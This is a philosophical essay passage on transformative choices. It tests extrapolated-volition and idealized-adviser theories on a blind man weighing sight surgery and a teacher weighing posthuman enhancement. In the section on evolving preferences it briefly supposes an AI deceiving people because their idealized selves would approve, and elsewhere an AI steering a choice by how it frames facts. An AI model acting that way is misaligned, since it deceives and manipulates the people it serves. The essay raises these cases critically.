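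If "knew more" includes knowing what the experience feels like, the AI has to give the extrapolated Ravi that experience, or something equivalent. Doing so may change what he cares about, replacing some of the preferences the clause was meant to inform. Arbital concedes that even terms like "know more" seem value-laden.

Yudkowsky's clause about extrapolating people as they would wish suggests asking Ravi whether he wants the AI to consult a version of him who has experienced sight. If he says yes, that version has an authority the happy vampires never had over Marta, because Ravi has granted it. But if he can't decide about the operation, he may not be able to decide about this either, especially if he can guess what the sighted version would say.

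### Four ways to find out what Ravi wants

The AI could simply tell Ravi the risks of surgery, the chance of useful vision, and how earlier patients were spending their days five years later. If he wrongly believes that most patients lose their sharp hearing, he will learn that they don't. This corrects his mistakes and lets him decide by his present values, which is reassuring if those are the values that should count.

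An AI could accurately describe the same operation to Ravi in many ways. A description that begins with his daughter's face might persuade him to have it, while one that begins with months of confusing shapes might discourage him. If Ravi has no settled preference, the AI could create one by choosing where to begin.

Alternatively, the AI could predict what Ravi will think after he has lived with sight. Suppose it predicts that in five years he will call the operation the best decision of his life. This gives Ravi evidence about his own response, which the general facts didn't. But it supports having the operation only if the sighted Ravi's values count. Yudkowsky makes this point in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson. Yudkowsky says that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't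 want an AI to give him heroin for that reason. He would prefer to have his possible futures judged by his current values, which include how much he now cares about satisfying desires he would acquire later.

The AI might also predict that Ravi will be just as pleased if he declines the operation. Fred would regret choosing box A but not box B, so the AI can use his predicted regret to identify the right box. It can't do this for Ravi, who would regret neither choice. Yudkowsky's "muddle" covers people who would be dissatisfied whatever they got, but he has no term for people who would be satisfied either way, and they are just as hard to advise.

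Judging by current values can also go badly wrong. In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to this. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the future the AI was about to create and answer only yes or no, but a judge from 1800 might well have rejected the America of 2000.

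So people who always trust their current values may reject moral progress, while those who always trust their future values will take heroin. Arbital counts a change in values as progress if it would come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. That works for both examples, since a person could come to accept interracial marriage through argument, whereas heroin changes people without giving them any arguments. But seeing for the first time or holding your newborn child can also change what you care about without giving you an argument, and neither seems much like taking heroin. It is unclear whether these changes count as progress under Arbital's test.

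A third procedure is to have the sighted Ravi advise the blind one, much as Lonnie's informed self advised Lonnie in Railton's theory. The sighted Ravi may love painting but realize that his blind self has no wish to look at pictures. He can also answer questions that general facts don't cover. For example, he can tell the blind Ravi that he will still hear when a string is slightly flat but will stop noticing tiredness in people's voices.

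The sighted Ravi still needs to know whose values his advice should serve. If he must recommend whatever best serves the blind Ravi's values, he supplies only information, and the present self's values determine the advice. If he can add that Ravi will come to love colour, and that this is worth some loss of hearing, he is relying on values that Ravi doesn't have yet. A sensible adviser might consider both sets of values, but somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each, and that is hard to justify, as we saw with Pettigrew's weights.

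Finally, the AI could let many versions of Ravi vote and bargain in Muehlhauser and Williamson's parliament, which they based on Bostrom's idea. This could reveal agreement that one adviser would miss. For instance, every version might want an experienced surgeon, and those opposed to the operation might accept it if Ravi waited until his daughter had left school.

Whoever sets up the parliament has to choose its members, their voting power and what happens if they can't agree. The last choice matters more than it might seem. In Bostrom's original version, which he designed for people unsure which ethical theory is right, the members negotiate knowing that each has some chance of becoming dictator. Arbital reports an objection to this from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose that 1% of the members sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, which would be 100 times as bad for the others as the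 best outcome would be good. If the others value the best outcome at 1, then choosing a dictator at random is worth this much to them:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

They would do better to let the 1% have everything in exchange for not creating hell, an outcome that would be worth 0 to them. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky agreed that this was a good enough reason to reject the random dictator. He added that people of ordinary human intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement CEV anyway.

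Ravi's possible selves are unlikely to want to torture one another, but their parliament would still need a rule for deadlock. The selves who oppose the operation would have little reason to compromise if deadlock meant he didn't have it, and more reason if deadlock were settled by a coin toss. Whoever chooses the rule therefore influences whether Ravi will see.

### Testing the replies to Sobel

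Muehlhauser and Williamson ask whether David Sobel's objections to ideal advisers also threaten CEV when an AI applies it to one person. Their main defence is that CEV is a way to find out what is good for someone, not a definition of it, so it can make some mistakes as long as the resulting future is good to live in.

They think the parliament also answers several of Sobel's objections directly. Informed versions of a person who disagree can reach a decision by voting, but that doesn't make the decision right. A commenter on the paper points out that people don't accept a parliament as the final answer to how one person's well-being compares with another's, and asks why it would work any better within a single person.

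The parliament also avoids the problems with Sobel's amnesiac adviser, because each member lives only one life and has nothing to forget. But it gives up the adviser's main attraction, which was that she knew every life from experience. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that no member has the experience to compare their own life with all the others. A Ravi who has enjoyed thirty years of sight, for example, may badly misjudge what the next thirty would have been like without it.

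They are less confident about Sobel's suggestion that a perfected adviser might think the actual person would be better off dead. Yudkowsky has a good reply. He says that people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, so an ordinary life might look like a terrible loss to an adviser used to perfection. But this tendency also makes people's preferences inconsistent, and the AI would have to remove the inconsistency anyway by giving each outcome a value that didn't depend on the adviser's own position. The adviser could then see that even a modest improvement would delight the actual person. Another commenter gives a weaker reply, that an adviser who pitied the actual person would want to raise that person to the adviser's level. This assumes that becoming like the adviser would be good for the person, which is often what someone facing a transformative choice is unsure about.

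The defence that CEV only needs to be approximately right depends on there being something for it to approximate. Yudkowsky explains this with chess. Telling a computer to make "good moves" is useless, but a programmer can define a winning position. A good move is then one that leads to a win against any reply. No computer can search the whole game, but a shorter search can approximate the result. If the sighted and blind versions of Ravi still disagree once they have all the facts, there may be no equivalent of checkmate. An imperfect method could still be nearly right about what they agree on, but being nearly right about the operation might not mean anything.

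Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that the AI must not force people's wishes to agree, and that it might find humanity doesn't want anything coherent. Arbital's example is that nearly everyone would want to avoid being turned into paperclips, but people might never agree on the best pizza topping. The AI should keep people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings. By the same reasoning, it should probably let Ravi decide about his own eyes.

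That is a sensible answer when people can choose separately. It is less helpful when the AI has to decide for everyone, for example on whether people may make irreversible changes to their own minds. Some people will lose values they care about now if it allows these changes, but forbidding them will prevent others from becoming people they would have been glad to be.

It is also unclear how often people's extrapolated wishes would agree. Yudkowsky expects many disagreements to shrink, because they rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning. *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues that agreement gets harder the further we extrapolate, because people's ideas of who they wish they were differ more than their everyday preferences do. It suggests finding what people agree on before extrapolating. Each view could be right about different disagreements. Two people who disagree about whether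 Ravi's operation is safe should agree once they know the complication rate. But if they disagree about whether it is better to be curious or content, becoming more like the people they wish they were may push them further apart.

### Several acceptable answers

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) criticizes the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealized version of them would value it. He doubts that idealizing will always produce a single answer, even in principle. People's values consist of conflicting desires and habits, which idealizing is supposed to make consistent. We therefore can't check the method by asking whether it kept the person's values the same, as we could if they had a clear set of values to hold fixed while we added information.

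Carlsmith imagines a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world contains intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. He can't explain why this is good, but he insists that filling the world with happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He may have discovered something precious or become an alien who no longer speaks for Carlsmith, and Carlsmith isn't sure there is a fact about which.

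A more ordinary example is a novel that turns altruists into egoists without containing any falsehoods or errors of logic. Everyone who has read it thinks it opened their eyes, while an altruist who hasn't read it may consider it brainwashing. To idealize the altruist's values, we have to decide whether the idealized altruist has read the novel, and that decision largely determines the result.

Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing a method of idealization, and finds problems with each:

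- We could choose one without consulting the person, such as giving them all the facts. But facts don't say how to weigh one value against another, and people might end up with different values if they learned the same facts in a different order.
- We could use the method the person currently favours. But people can be as torn about this as about anything else, and they might favour a method they would reject if they understood it better.
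- We could use the method their idealized self would favour. But we can't identify that self until we have chosen a method. Many methods would also approve of themselves, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips may be grateful for the brainwashing.

Adding checks doesn't solve the problem. Even if ten copies of Carlsmith thought for a thousand years, and ten more spent a thousand years checking each step, he could still ask for a hundred copies or a billion years.

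Carlsmith accepts that most reasonable methods of idealizing a person might give the same answers to many questions. Hardly any of his idealized selves would want him to spend his life eating bricks, for example. Where the answers differ, he thinks people can treat their idealized selves as advisers but have to choose for themselves, and that by choosing they partly create their values. A friend of his worried that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and Carlsmith replies that the friend is free to reject that self.

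If Carlsmith is right, Ravi could reasonably have the operation or decline it, and no further investigation would show that either choice was required. Ravi may find that a relief, but he still has to choose. Carlsmith thinks such a choice would differ from picking between two identical boxes of cereal, though he admits he hasn't worked out how.

Deferring to an idealized self is riskier for people with firm convictions than for people who are undecided, like Ravi. One could argue that deferring is still the safer bet for him, because he gains if the methods of idealization agree and loses nothing if they disagree, since no answer is then better than another. But Hanna could give up her faith on the advice of an idealized self that was only one of many she might have consulted.

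Carlsmith's view is also harder to build into an AI than to live by. If Ravi partly creates his values by choosing, an AI that chose between his idealized selves for him would take away his part in creating those values.

### Whether a simulated Ravi would be a person

To predict how Ravi would feel after five years of sight, an AI might need a very detailed model of him. Arbital's *Mindcrime* compares this to modelling an aeroplane. A rough model needs only the plane's shape, mass and engine power, but a model that engineers can rely on has to include the air flowing over the wings, and its calculations come to resemble a simulation of the plane in flight. Similarly, the model that best predicts a person might itself be conscious while it runs. As Arbital explains, there is a moral problem if the model is a person at all, even if it isn't the same person as Ravi.

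In *The Interests of Digital Minds*, Bostrom contrasts kicking over a small pile of pebbles with kicking a dog. The pebbles have no interests, so you can't wrong them, although you may wrong whoever stacked them. A simulated Ravi who could suffer would have interests of his own. If an AI simulated a thousand versions of him for his parliament, and 300 of them found sight bewildering and became depressed, it would have caused 300 people years of misery to advise one person. It might also kill all thousand when it switched them off.

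A reader commenting on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* quotes a passage from Iain M. Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata* about civilizations that run such simulations only if they intend to keep them going indefinitely. This would avoid killing the simulated people but would not prevent their misery.

Yudkowsky raised the problem in 2004. He pointed out that we can imagine other people without creating them, and hoped that an AI could also make useful predictions from models that weren't conscious. Using only such models might limit how accurately it could predict any one person, but groups can be easier to predict. Without modelling anyone in full, an AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something. But he worried that ruling out conscious models could bias the results, perhaps especially about which simulations are conscious.

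Avoiding conscious models may be particularly hard for transformative experiences. If thousands of people like Ravi have already had the operation, an AI could probably predict from their reports that he will be glad he had it, without creating a conscious model. But the procedures that consult a sighted Ravi seem to need somebody who knows what seeing is like. Even a version who got that knowledge from Lewis's imagined neurosurgery would presumably be conscious. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know how to build a model that cares about conscious experiences without having any. He compares the problem to modelling things getting wet "without modeling any water".

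### Following preferences as they change

Recent work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people want or value, often treats people's values as changing over time. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates three problems: deciding what an AI should aim at, finding out what people want and what the AI's actions will lead to, and dealing with a target that changes over time. Predicting what Ravi would say about sight at fifty belongs to the second problem. Better prediction could solve that problem completely without settling whether the AI should act on what he would say.

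*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) shows how hard it can be to interpret a change even after it has happened. Over several sessions, two groups of participants came to base their moral decisions on fewer features of each case. If they had stopped thinking about all the information, an AI should arguably follow their earlier decisions, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should follow the later ones. The paper concludes that we need to know what caused the change. Knowing the cause would help with those participants, but Ravi could know that sight would cause his new preferences and still wonder whether to trust them.

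Refusing to follow any change in a person's preferences also has drawbacks. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that an AI aligned to a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term values. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) cite Paul to support a similar worry that tying people to their current values may prevent the transformative experiences through which values often change.

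In their mathematical model, a personal AI assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values and regularly moves it a fixed fraction of the way towards the user's current values. Suppose the fraction is 10%, and an operation suddenly moves one of Ravi's values from 0 to 1. The assistant's estimate will be about 0.52 after 7 updates and won't reach 0.9 until the 22nd. Until it catches up, the assistant will still be acting partly on Ravi's old values. A larger fraction would let it catch up sooner, but would also make it respond more to passing moods. Whatever the fraction, the assistant can detect a change only once it has begun, but Ravi needs advice before the operation.

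Other recent proposals don't rely on a final answer about what people would want. *Positive Alignment* (2026) aims to support human flourishing throughout the development and use of AI. It doesn't assume that everyone's flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, which seems to be the hope behind CEV. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that CEV makes everything depend on what people would want, so an AI would deceive people if it concluded that their idealized selves would approve of a kindly deception. The paper instead proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no extrapolated wish could override, because these help with almost any goal.

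This standard would protect Ravi from an AI that tricked him into the operation because it expected him to be grateful. It doesn't settle whether he should have the operation, and the paper leaves room for people to hold different values beyond the minimum. If Ravi asked the AI what he would think afterwards, it would have to tell him that he would probably be glad whichever he chose.

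## Choosing a posthuman life

Irene is a fifty-year-old maths teacher who plays chess with her brother every Thursday. A clinic has offered her a magnetic sense, an intelligence far beyond any human's and a thousand years of good health. She would be its first patient, so she can't ask earlier patients how they liked the change, as Ravi could about being able to see. Afterwards, she may have some thoughts and feelings that no human mind could have.

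*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far greater than any present human could reach without new technology. The three general capacities are staying healthy and active, thinking (including appreciating music and humour), and enjoying life and responding to it with suitable emotions. The magnetic sense alone might not make Irene posthuman, but the extra intelligence or centuries of life would.

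Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people alive today. He sets aside cost, danger and the effects on society, and accepts that other posthuman lives would be wretched. So even if he is right, Irene has to ask which kind of life the clinic is offering.

### People who already have more

Much of Bostrom's evidence comes from people who have more of some capacity than most of us do. Many people say they would like to live to between 85 and 90, but old people in reasonable health overwhelmingly want to go on living. Bostrom thinks they are better placed to judge the value of another year than when they were younger. In a study he cites of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health.

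Bostrom also distrusts what people say about long lives in the abstract. In one survey, only 27% of people said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% of the same people said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no alcohol. He suspects that people try to sound wise about death when they answer the first question, while the second seems more like a real choice.

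This is good evidence that Irene would want her hundredth year if she were healthy, but weaker evidence that she would want her five-hundredth. She wouldn't have to judge all thousand years at once, though, because she could decide about each year when she got there. Bostrom also points out that being able to live longer doesn't oblige anyone to do so.

Bostrom's evidence about intelligence is that gifted people seem at least as keen to improve as everybody else. A talented musician, for example, usually works harder at music than someone with no ear for it. If extra ability is rewarding up to the top of the human range, it would be odd for the rewards to stop exactly there. Bostrom says he relies on anecdote and personal observation, and he admits in a footnote that the gifted may simply be the people who cared most to begin with, which is the same selection effect that spoiled the surveys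 of parents.

He also has an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's testimony. He imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and a sea, and tells the others that so much land probably contains something valuable. Similarly, posthuman capacities would make possible far more kinds of life than human capacities do, and it would be surprising if all the best lives were among the few we can already lead.

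That seems right about the best lives. But a larger range of possible lives probably includes worse ones as well as better ones, and Irene would get whichever life the clinic's treatment happened to produce, without being able to choose the best.

### Values she may already have

In an earlier paper, *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom argues that posthuman goods could already be among Irene's values. He uses David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it if you were fully acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. Merely wanting something is not enough, so a smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't want it does not value it.

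Suppose there is a posthuman art form that Irene would want to love if she could take it in. On this theory, it is already one of her values, although she has never heard of it. Bostrom concludes that people can explore posthuman life without giving up their present values.

By 2008 he was more cautious about what anyone could show in this way. Even if everyone now alive thought becoming posthuman was desirable, Lewis's theory wouldn't imply that it was, because no one now alive is perfectly informed, perfectly rational or fully acquainted with posthuman life.

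Lewis asked people only to imagine a thing completely, not to live it. But Irene can't imagine a thought too complicated for a human mind unless she has a mind that could think it. The treatment would give her one, and it might also change what she wants.

Philosophers who study dispositions face a similar problem. C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire beside a device that makes the wire live whenever something is about to touch it. The wire would carry a current if you touched it, but it isn't live now. Lewis later accepted that, because of cases like this, we can't identify a thing's dispositions simply by what it would do. On his revised view, a thing has a disposition only if it already has some property that would produce the response if the thing kept that property during the test.

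Under the revision, Irene can claim to value some posthuman goods now, but not others. She already takes pleasure in surprising proofs. If that same pleasure, unchanged, would make her love a far deeper kind of mathematics, she can fairly claim to value that mathematics now. She cannot if the treatment would have to install the love along with the understanding, because it would then be doing the same thing as Martin's device.

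Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) includes a story that fits the second possibility. A rich man leaves his fortune to a foundation for the benefit of his portable room heater, and the foundation sets out to give the heater a mind. It is hard to believe that the heater already valued the things it would later enjoy. Irene starts with much more than the heater, since she already has a mind. But Bostrom expects some posthuman emotions to need brain structures that humans have never had, and her present dispositions may have as little to do with those emotions as the heater's had to do with its later enjoyment.

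So a present human can probably still be the relevant judge of some parts of a posthuman life. Irene can't tell beforehand how much of it she can judge, and the same operation at the clinic would change both what she understands and what she wants.

### Agar's case for stopping early

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks Irene should refuse. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2013), he accepts moderate enhancement, which takes people to the limits of present human ability or slightly past them, but rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond. Unlike many critics of enhancement, he doesn't mind whether the method is a gene, a drug or better schooling. McBain (2014), in a review of the book, explains that for Agar only the extent of the change matters.

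Agar separates the external goods of an activity, which people could in principle get in some other way, from its internal goods, which come only from doing it. In chess, prize money is an external good, and the satisfaction of working out a winning attack is an internal one. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could assess 200 million positions a second. With a chip that did the same, Irene would win a lot of prize money, but Agar thinks she would lose what makes chess worth playing.

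Agar argues that as people's abilities increase, external goods keep increasing, while internal goods increase for a while and then decline. He accepts, for example, that radically enhanced scientists might cure cancer. He explains the decline in internal goods by saying that people value achievements they can imagine from the inside. Anyone who has kicked a football can faintly imagine what Lionel Messi experiences, but nobody can imagine what it would be like to run a marathon in fifteen minutes (about 170 kilometres an hour), one of Agar's examples of radical enhancement.

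*Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (Danaher, 2014) presents this as a claim about prudence. The claim has an obvious weakness, because Irene's inability to imagine an activity is poor evidence about how good it would be for her once she could do it. Bostrom points out that young children can't see why adults care so much about romantic love. He also denies that new abilities spoil old pleasures, since people who learn to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs. If chess became too easy for Irene, she could take up something harder.

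A review of *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes the same reply about bored geniuses, and complains that Agar's psychology is speculative throughout. For example, Agar thinks people who expected to live for centuries would give up fast cars and exotic travel because they had so much life to lose. The reviewer answers that young people already risk their lives for fun, even though most of their lives are still ahead of them.

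Agar has a better argument here than the reviewer allows. Suppose a trip carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. By going, Irene loses about a day and a half of expected life if she has forty years left, but more than five weeks if she has a thousand. A sensible person with a thousand years left might well stay at home, even if teenagers take such risks.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from leading a dull life, and notes that sufficiently advanced technology could remove the feeling by adjusting the mind. A posthuman Irene would therefore be less likely to feel bored, but her contentment, like the vampires' approval, would be almost no evidence that her life was good.

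Agar doesn't need to predict that she would be miserable, though. According to Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, Agar thinks people should judge radical enhancement by the values they have now, even if they would acquire new ones. Davies (2016), in *Enhancement and the conservative bias*, reports that Agar even thinks we should avoid losing touch with what we value now if the replacements would be objectively better.

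Particular attachments make that less stubborn than it sounds. *Human Enhancement and the Story of Job* (Agar and McDonald, 2017) applies the idea of transformative change to enhancement. Its title refers to a man in the Bible who loses his children and his livestock. God later gives him twice as many animals as before and the same number of children. The new animals may make up for the ones he lost, but the new children can't replace the dead ones, however wonderful they are. Irene may likewise feel that nothing could replace her brother, or being somebody who looks forward to Thursdays.

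However, this gives her a reason to refuse that other reasons could outweigh. People can be right to leave places they love for better ones. It also matters whether Irene would lose the attachment or only add to it. Bostrom discusses a Mr Bloggs whose deepest commitment is to his wife, who can't bear the idea of him becoming posthuman. Bostrom accepts that the change might be bad for Bloggs, but he thinks most commitments would survive it. Irene, for example, could keep visiting her brother after gaining a magnetic sense.

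### Whether she would still be Irene

Agar also fears that radical enhancement would end the human subject's life. A posthuman Irene would find her old achievements so trivial that she would stop thinking about them, and he believes the memories holding her life together would fade. He doubts that human memory could sustain one identity for two hundred years.

The bioethicist Walter Glannon has argued similarly that such long lives are undesirable. Bostrom replies that the same reasoning would make it undesirable for small children to grow up, since adults can't remember being two. He adds that better memory could be part of the treatment, and that a sudden gain in life expectancy needn't destroy the person who receives it. A man on death row with one day to live would still be the same man if a pardon gave him another forty years, even though this would multiply his remaining life by more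 than 14,000.

These replies answer the worry about length well. They are less convincing about intelligence, where Bostrom himself says the case is less clear. The posthuman Irene might remember every Thursday perfectly and still have outgrown them all, as an adult outgrows a favourite rattle.

Some of Agar's other arguments are about the people who stay human. He worries that posthumans would have a higher moral status, so a rescuer who could save only a human or a posthuman would have to choose the posthuman, as we would save a person before a cat. The Notre Dame reviewer replies that posthumans with better moral judgement might treat us more considerately than we treat cats. Even if Agar is right, his worry would be a reason for society to forbid the clinic's treatment, and Irene could still wonder whether the treatment would be good for her.

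Agar's middle position suits someone who wants a slightly better memory and ten more healthy years. She would understand what she was getting and would keep most of what she cares about. But McBain finds the defence of moderate enhancement thin and says readers will wonder where its limits are. If the limit depends on human norms, it will change as those norms change.

### Outcomes nobody can list

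Irene might try to decide by calculating expected utility, which requires a list of outcomes. She can think of a few, such as being delighted, lonely or bored, but she knows the list is incomplete. A nurse in 1900 trying to predict life in 2000 might have thought of flying machines, but she would not have predicted that people would compare themselves with strangers on a screen all day.

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, argue that Paul's epistemic transformation is best understood as "awareness growth". The chooser knows neither what the possible outcomes are nor which one will occur, and she expects to discover the possibilities by going ahead. Her awareness can grow in two ways. A parent may discover a possibility she had missed, such as a kind of tiredness in which she can still function reasonably well.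 Or she may discover that a possibility she had listed needs dividing, because how much she enjoys company now depends on how sociable her child is.

In *Real World Problems* (2018), Paul and the economist John Quiggin argue that besides rules for perfectly informed people, we need rules for people who must deliberate from their own point of view with an incomplete grasp of the facts. An engineer at the clinic might know of a side effect that Irene has never considered. He could say what it would be best for her to do, but until he tells her, she has to decide using the possibilities she knows about. Paul and Quiggin have also written about university education as a transformative experience, using the phrase "awareness of unawareness". A new student can know that some ideas will change how she thinks without being able to name them.

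Irene can do something similar by adding a "catch-all" to her list, an outcome that stands for everything she hasn't thought of. Suppose she gives staying human a value of 0 and fills in the rest like this, with numbers invented for the purpose:

| | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A posthuman life she enjoys | 0.5 | 20 |
| A lonely posthuman life | 0.2 | −10 |
| Something she hasn't thought of | 0.3 | *c* |

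The treatment is then worth 10 − 2 + 0.3*c*, or 8 + 0.3*c*, which is above 0 as long as *c* is above about −27. So the catch-all already lets Irene work out how bad the surprises would have to be, on average, before she should refuse. If she accepts all the other figures and still prefers to stay human, she must be valuing the unknown at less than about −27, and she can ask herself whether she really thinks it is that bad.

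It can't tell her what *c* should be. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that she ask how she would value the unlisted outcomes if she were more aware of them but otherwise the same. If she has several guesses, she should take their average, weighted by probability:

*c* = the sum of (the probability of each more-aware valuation × the value it gives)

Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that a more aware Irene would value the unlisted outcomes at 10, and a 40% chance that she would value them at −40. Then *c* is 6 − 16 = −10, and the treatment is worth 5. The formula holds only if Irene expects her awareness to grow and nothing else about her to change, expects her probabilities for the three rows to stay the same, and does not mind which of the valuations she ends up with.

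The first condition is easy enough to imagine for a parent who learns about a new kind of tiredness, but much harder to imagine for Irene. If being aware of posthuman thoughts takes a posthuman mind, there may be no possible Irene who is more aware but otherwise the same. Steele and Stefánsson answer that people can defer only to possible future selves who are more enlightened, and that everyone must have at least a little confidence that such a self is possible. But if that self is very unlikely, Irene would be valuing the treatment from the perspective of someone she will almost certainly not become.

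People can also estimate *c* from experience. Grant and Quiggin, two economists, show formally how people can gather evidence of their own unawareness by remembering what they once failed to foresee and noticing what others overlook. Steele and Stefánsson attribute to them a version of Murphy's law for environmental projects, according to which the unexpected is always bad. In *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2013), Grant and Quiggin interpret precaution as a rule of thumb for people who may face nasty surprises.

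Steele and Stefánsson prefer narrower lessons. Someone who has changed career several times may have found some of the surprises moderately good and others moderately bad. Irene has changed jobs and moved house, and could average over the surprises those changes brought. But she has never exchanged her mind for a different kind, so it is unclear which of her past decisions this one resembles. Her experience also sets no upper limit on how bad a surprise could be for a being that might be able to suffer for centuries in ways humans can't.

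Another approach is to value the unknown for being unknown, which is close to Paul's suggestion of choosing for the sake of revelation. Steele and Stefánsson consider this a last resort, because it leaves out everything about what might happen to Irene except that it would surprise her.

Bostrom's valley and Murphy's law suggest opposite expectations about unexplored country, and neither is silly. But the sage could walk back down, which Irene may be unable to do. Explorers who can leave the swamps and settle by the lakes have good reason to explore even when there are more swamps than lakes.

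### Trying it and going back

Suppose that the clinic offers Irene a year's trial, which costs her 1 in discomfort and lost time. There is a 0.3 chance that it gives her a life she would value at 20 by her present values. Otherwise it gives her a life she would value at −10. If she can count on reversing a bad result, which would return her to 0, the trial is worth:

0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 0 − 1 = 5

So she should try it, even though it will probably go badly. But now suppose that the treatment makes everyone wish to stay as they are, whatever the result. The clinic will still reverse it on request, but nobody ever asks:

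0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−10) − 1 = −2

By her present values, she should refuse. Agar calls changes like this rationally irreversible, because the person who has changed may no longer be able to see that the change was a mistake. He illustrates this with the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over sleeping people, keep their memories and replace their values. The new people feel much better and start converting their neighbours.

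The Notre Dame reviewer is unimpressed by the film. Romans thought Christians had lost their minds, and segregationists thought much the same of people who joined the civil rights movement. These examples are a fair warning against treating every eager convert as a victim. But Irene only needs to notice that her later wish to stay would be the same whether or not the treatment made her worse.

The option to reverse can make the trial worthwhile even if people don't always reverse bad results. If they reverse a fraction *r* of them, the trial is worth −2 + 7*r*, which is above 0 whenever *r* is more than two sevenths, or about 29%. Irene could not learn *r* from the clinic's figures on how many patients go back, since those figures might include people who left good lives because the first month was confusing.

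One solution is to return everyone to normal after a year and let them decide then, with their old values restored. This protects Irene from a treatment that makes people want to stay posthuman, but it helps her decide only if she remembers something useful about the year. Her human brain may not be able to hold what she understood as a posthuman, and the former colostomy patients seem to have had trouble recalling far simpler things. If she can't tell whether her year was good or bad, becoming posthuman again has an expected value of 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 = −1. She will therefore decline, and the trial will have left her worse off by 1 without helping her choose.

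Automatic return would also be hard on the posthuman Irene, who might beg the staff to leave her alone. She would be clearly refusing a procedure that the staff had permission for only on a form signed by a woman who no longer existed in quite the same way. People also may not go back to exactly 0. If gaining and then losing such a mind left Irene at −3 after a bad result, the first calculation would give 2.9 instead of 5.

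A better precaution is for Irene to write down in advance what would count as a bad result and ask somebody else to check. Her brother could see whether she still visited, told the truth and cared about her pupils. These tests use her present values and don't depend on whether her later self approves. But she can't write a test for a loss she has never thought of, which is the kind of loss the catch-all represented.

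### One step at a time

Irene could also become posthuman slowly, improving a little each year and stopping whenever she liked. Bostrom thinks a person would be most likely to survive the change this way. Ideally, she would freely choose each step, lose no old abilities, and keep her memories and many of her desires and friendships. The whole change would also make sense as part of her life story. In Bostrom's description, the person begins by concentrating better and enjoying music more. At 170, she is playing a new kind of game that draws on abilities humans don't have.

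This has advantages. After each step Irene would know something about the next one, so fewer outcomes would fall under the catch-all. Her friends could tell her if she was becoming unpleasant. If she approves of every step both before and after taking it, it may seem that she must approve of all the steps together.

She may not. Suppose that she always likes best the life one step beyond her own, and likes other lives less the further they are from that one. With invented numbers, her values might be:

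| | Life now | One step on | Two steps on | Three steps on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irene now | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Irene after one step | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Irene after two steps | 1 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Irene after three steps | −6 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

At every stage, Irene values the next life at 10 and her current one at 9, so she takes another step. Afterwards she values her new life at 9 and the one she left at 6, so she is glad she did. But the first Irene values the third life at only 6, less than the 9 she gives to staying as she is. A series of choices that each Irene endorses therefore leads to a life that the first Irene would have refused.

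If Irene can have one treatment and stop, she should have it. If she expects each treatment to lead to another, she is choosing between 9 and 6, and she should decline the first even though she would like its immediate result. Promising to stop won't help much, because after the treatment she will want to go on.

Bostrom's best example is growing up, which has the same structure. A six-year-old who saw an adult's week of meetings and tax returns might well refuse that life, but we don't conclude that growing up is a misfortune. Bostrom says that if people normally matured into posthumans, we would feel sorry for anyone who failed to, as we now do for a child who never develops adult abilities.

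Agar agrees that a child's maturing is a good transformative change. But we think so because we already have views about what adults can do that children can't, not only because adults are glad they grew up. A six-year-old also has few projects and promises to abandon, while Irene has thirty years of them. She would need a similar reason, which she could at least partly recognize now, to think that the later Irenes see more clearly and not just differently. She would have one if each step let her understand more of the mathematics she already loves, but not if each step just made her care a little less about other people, however happily she took the next.

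Even modest changes can be unsettling. Brennan discusses patients with Parkinson's disease who receive deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes send pulses to part of the brain. Some feel unlike themselves afterwards and wonder whether a new trait comes from them or from the device. Brennan expects people who seek enhancement to cope better, because they will have wanted the change and prepared for it. They may cope better, but being prepared doesn't by itself give them reason to think the change will be an improvement.

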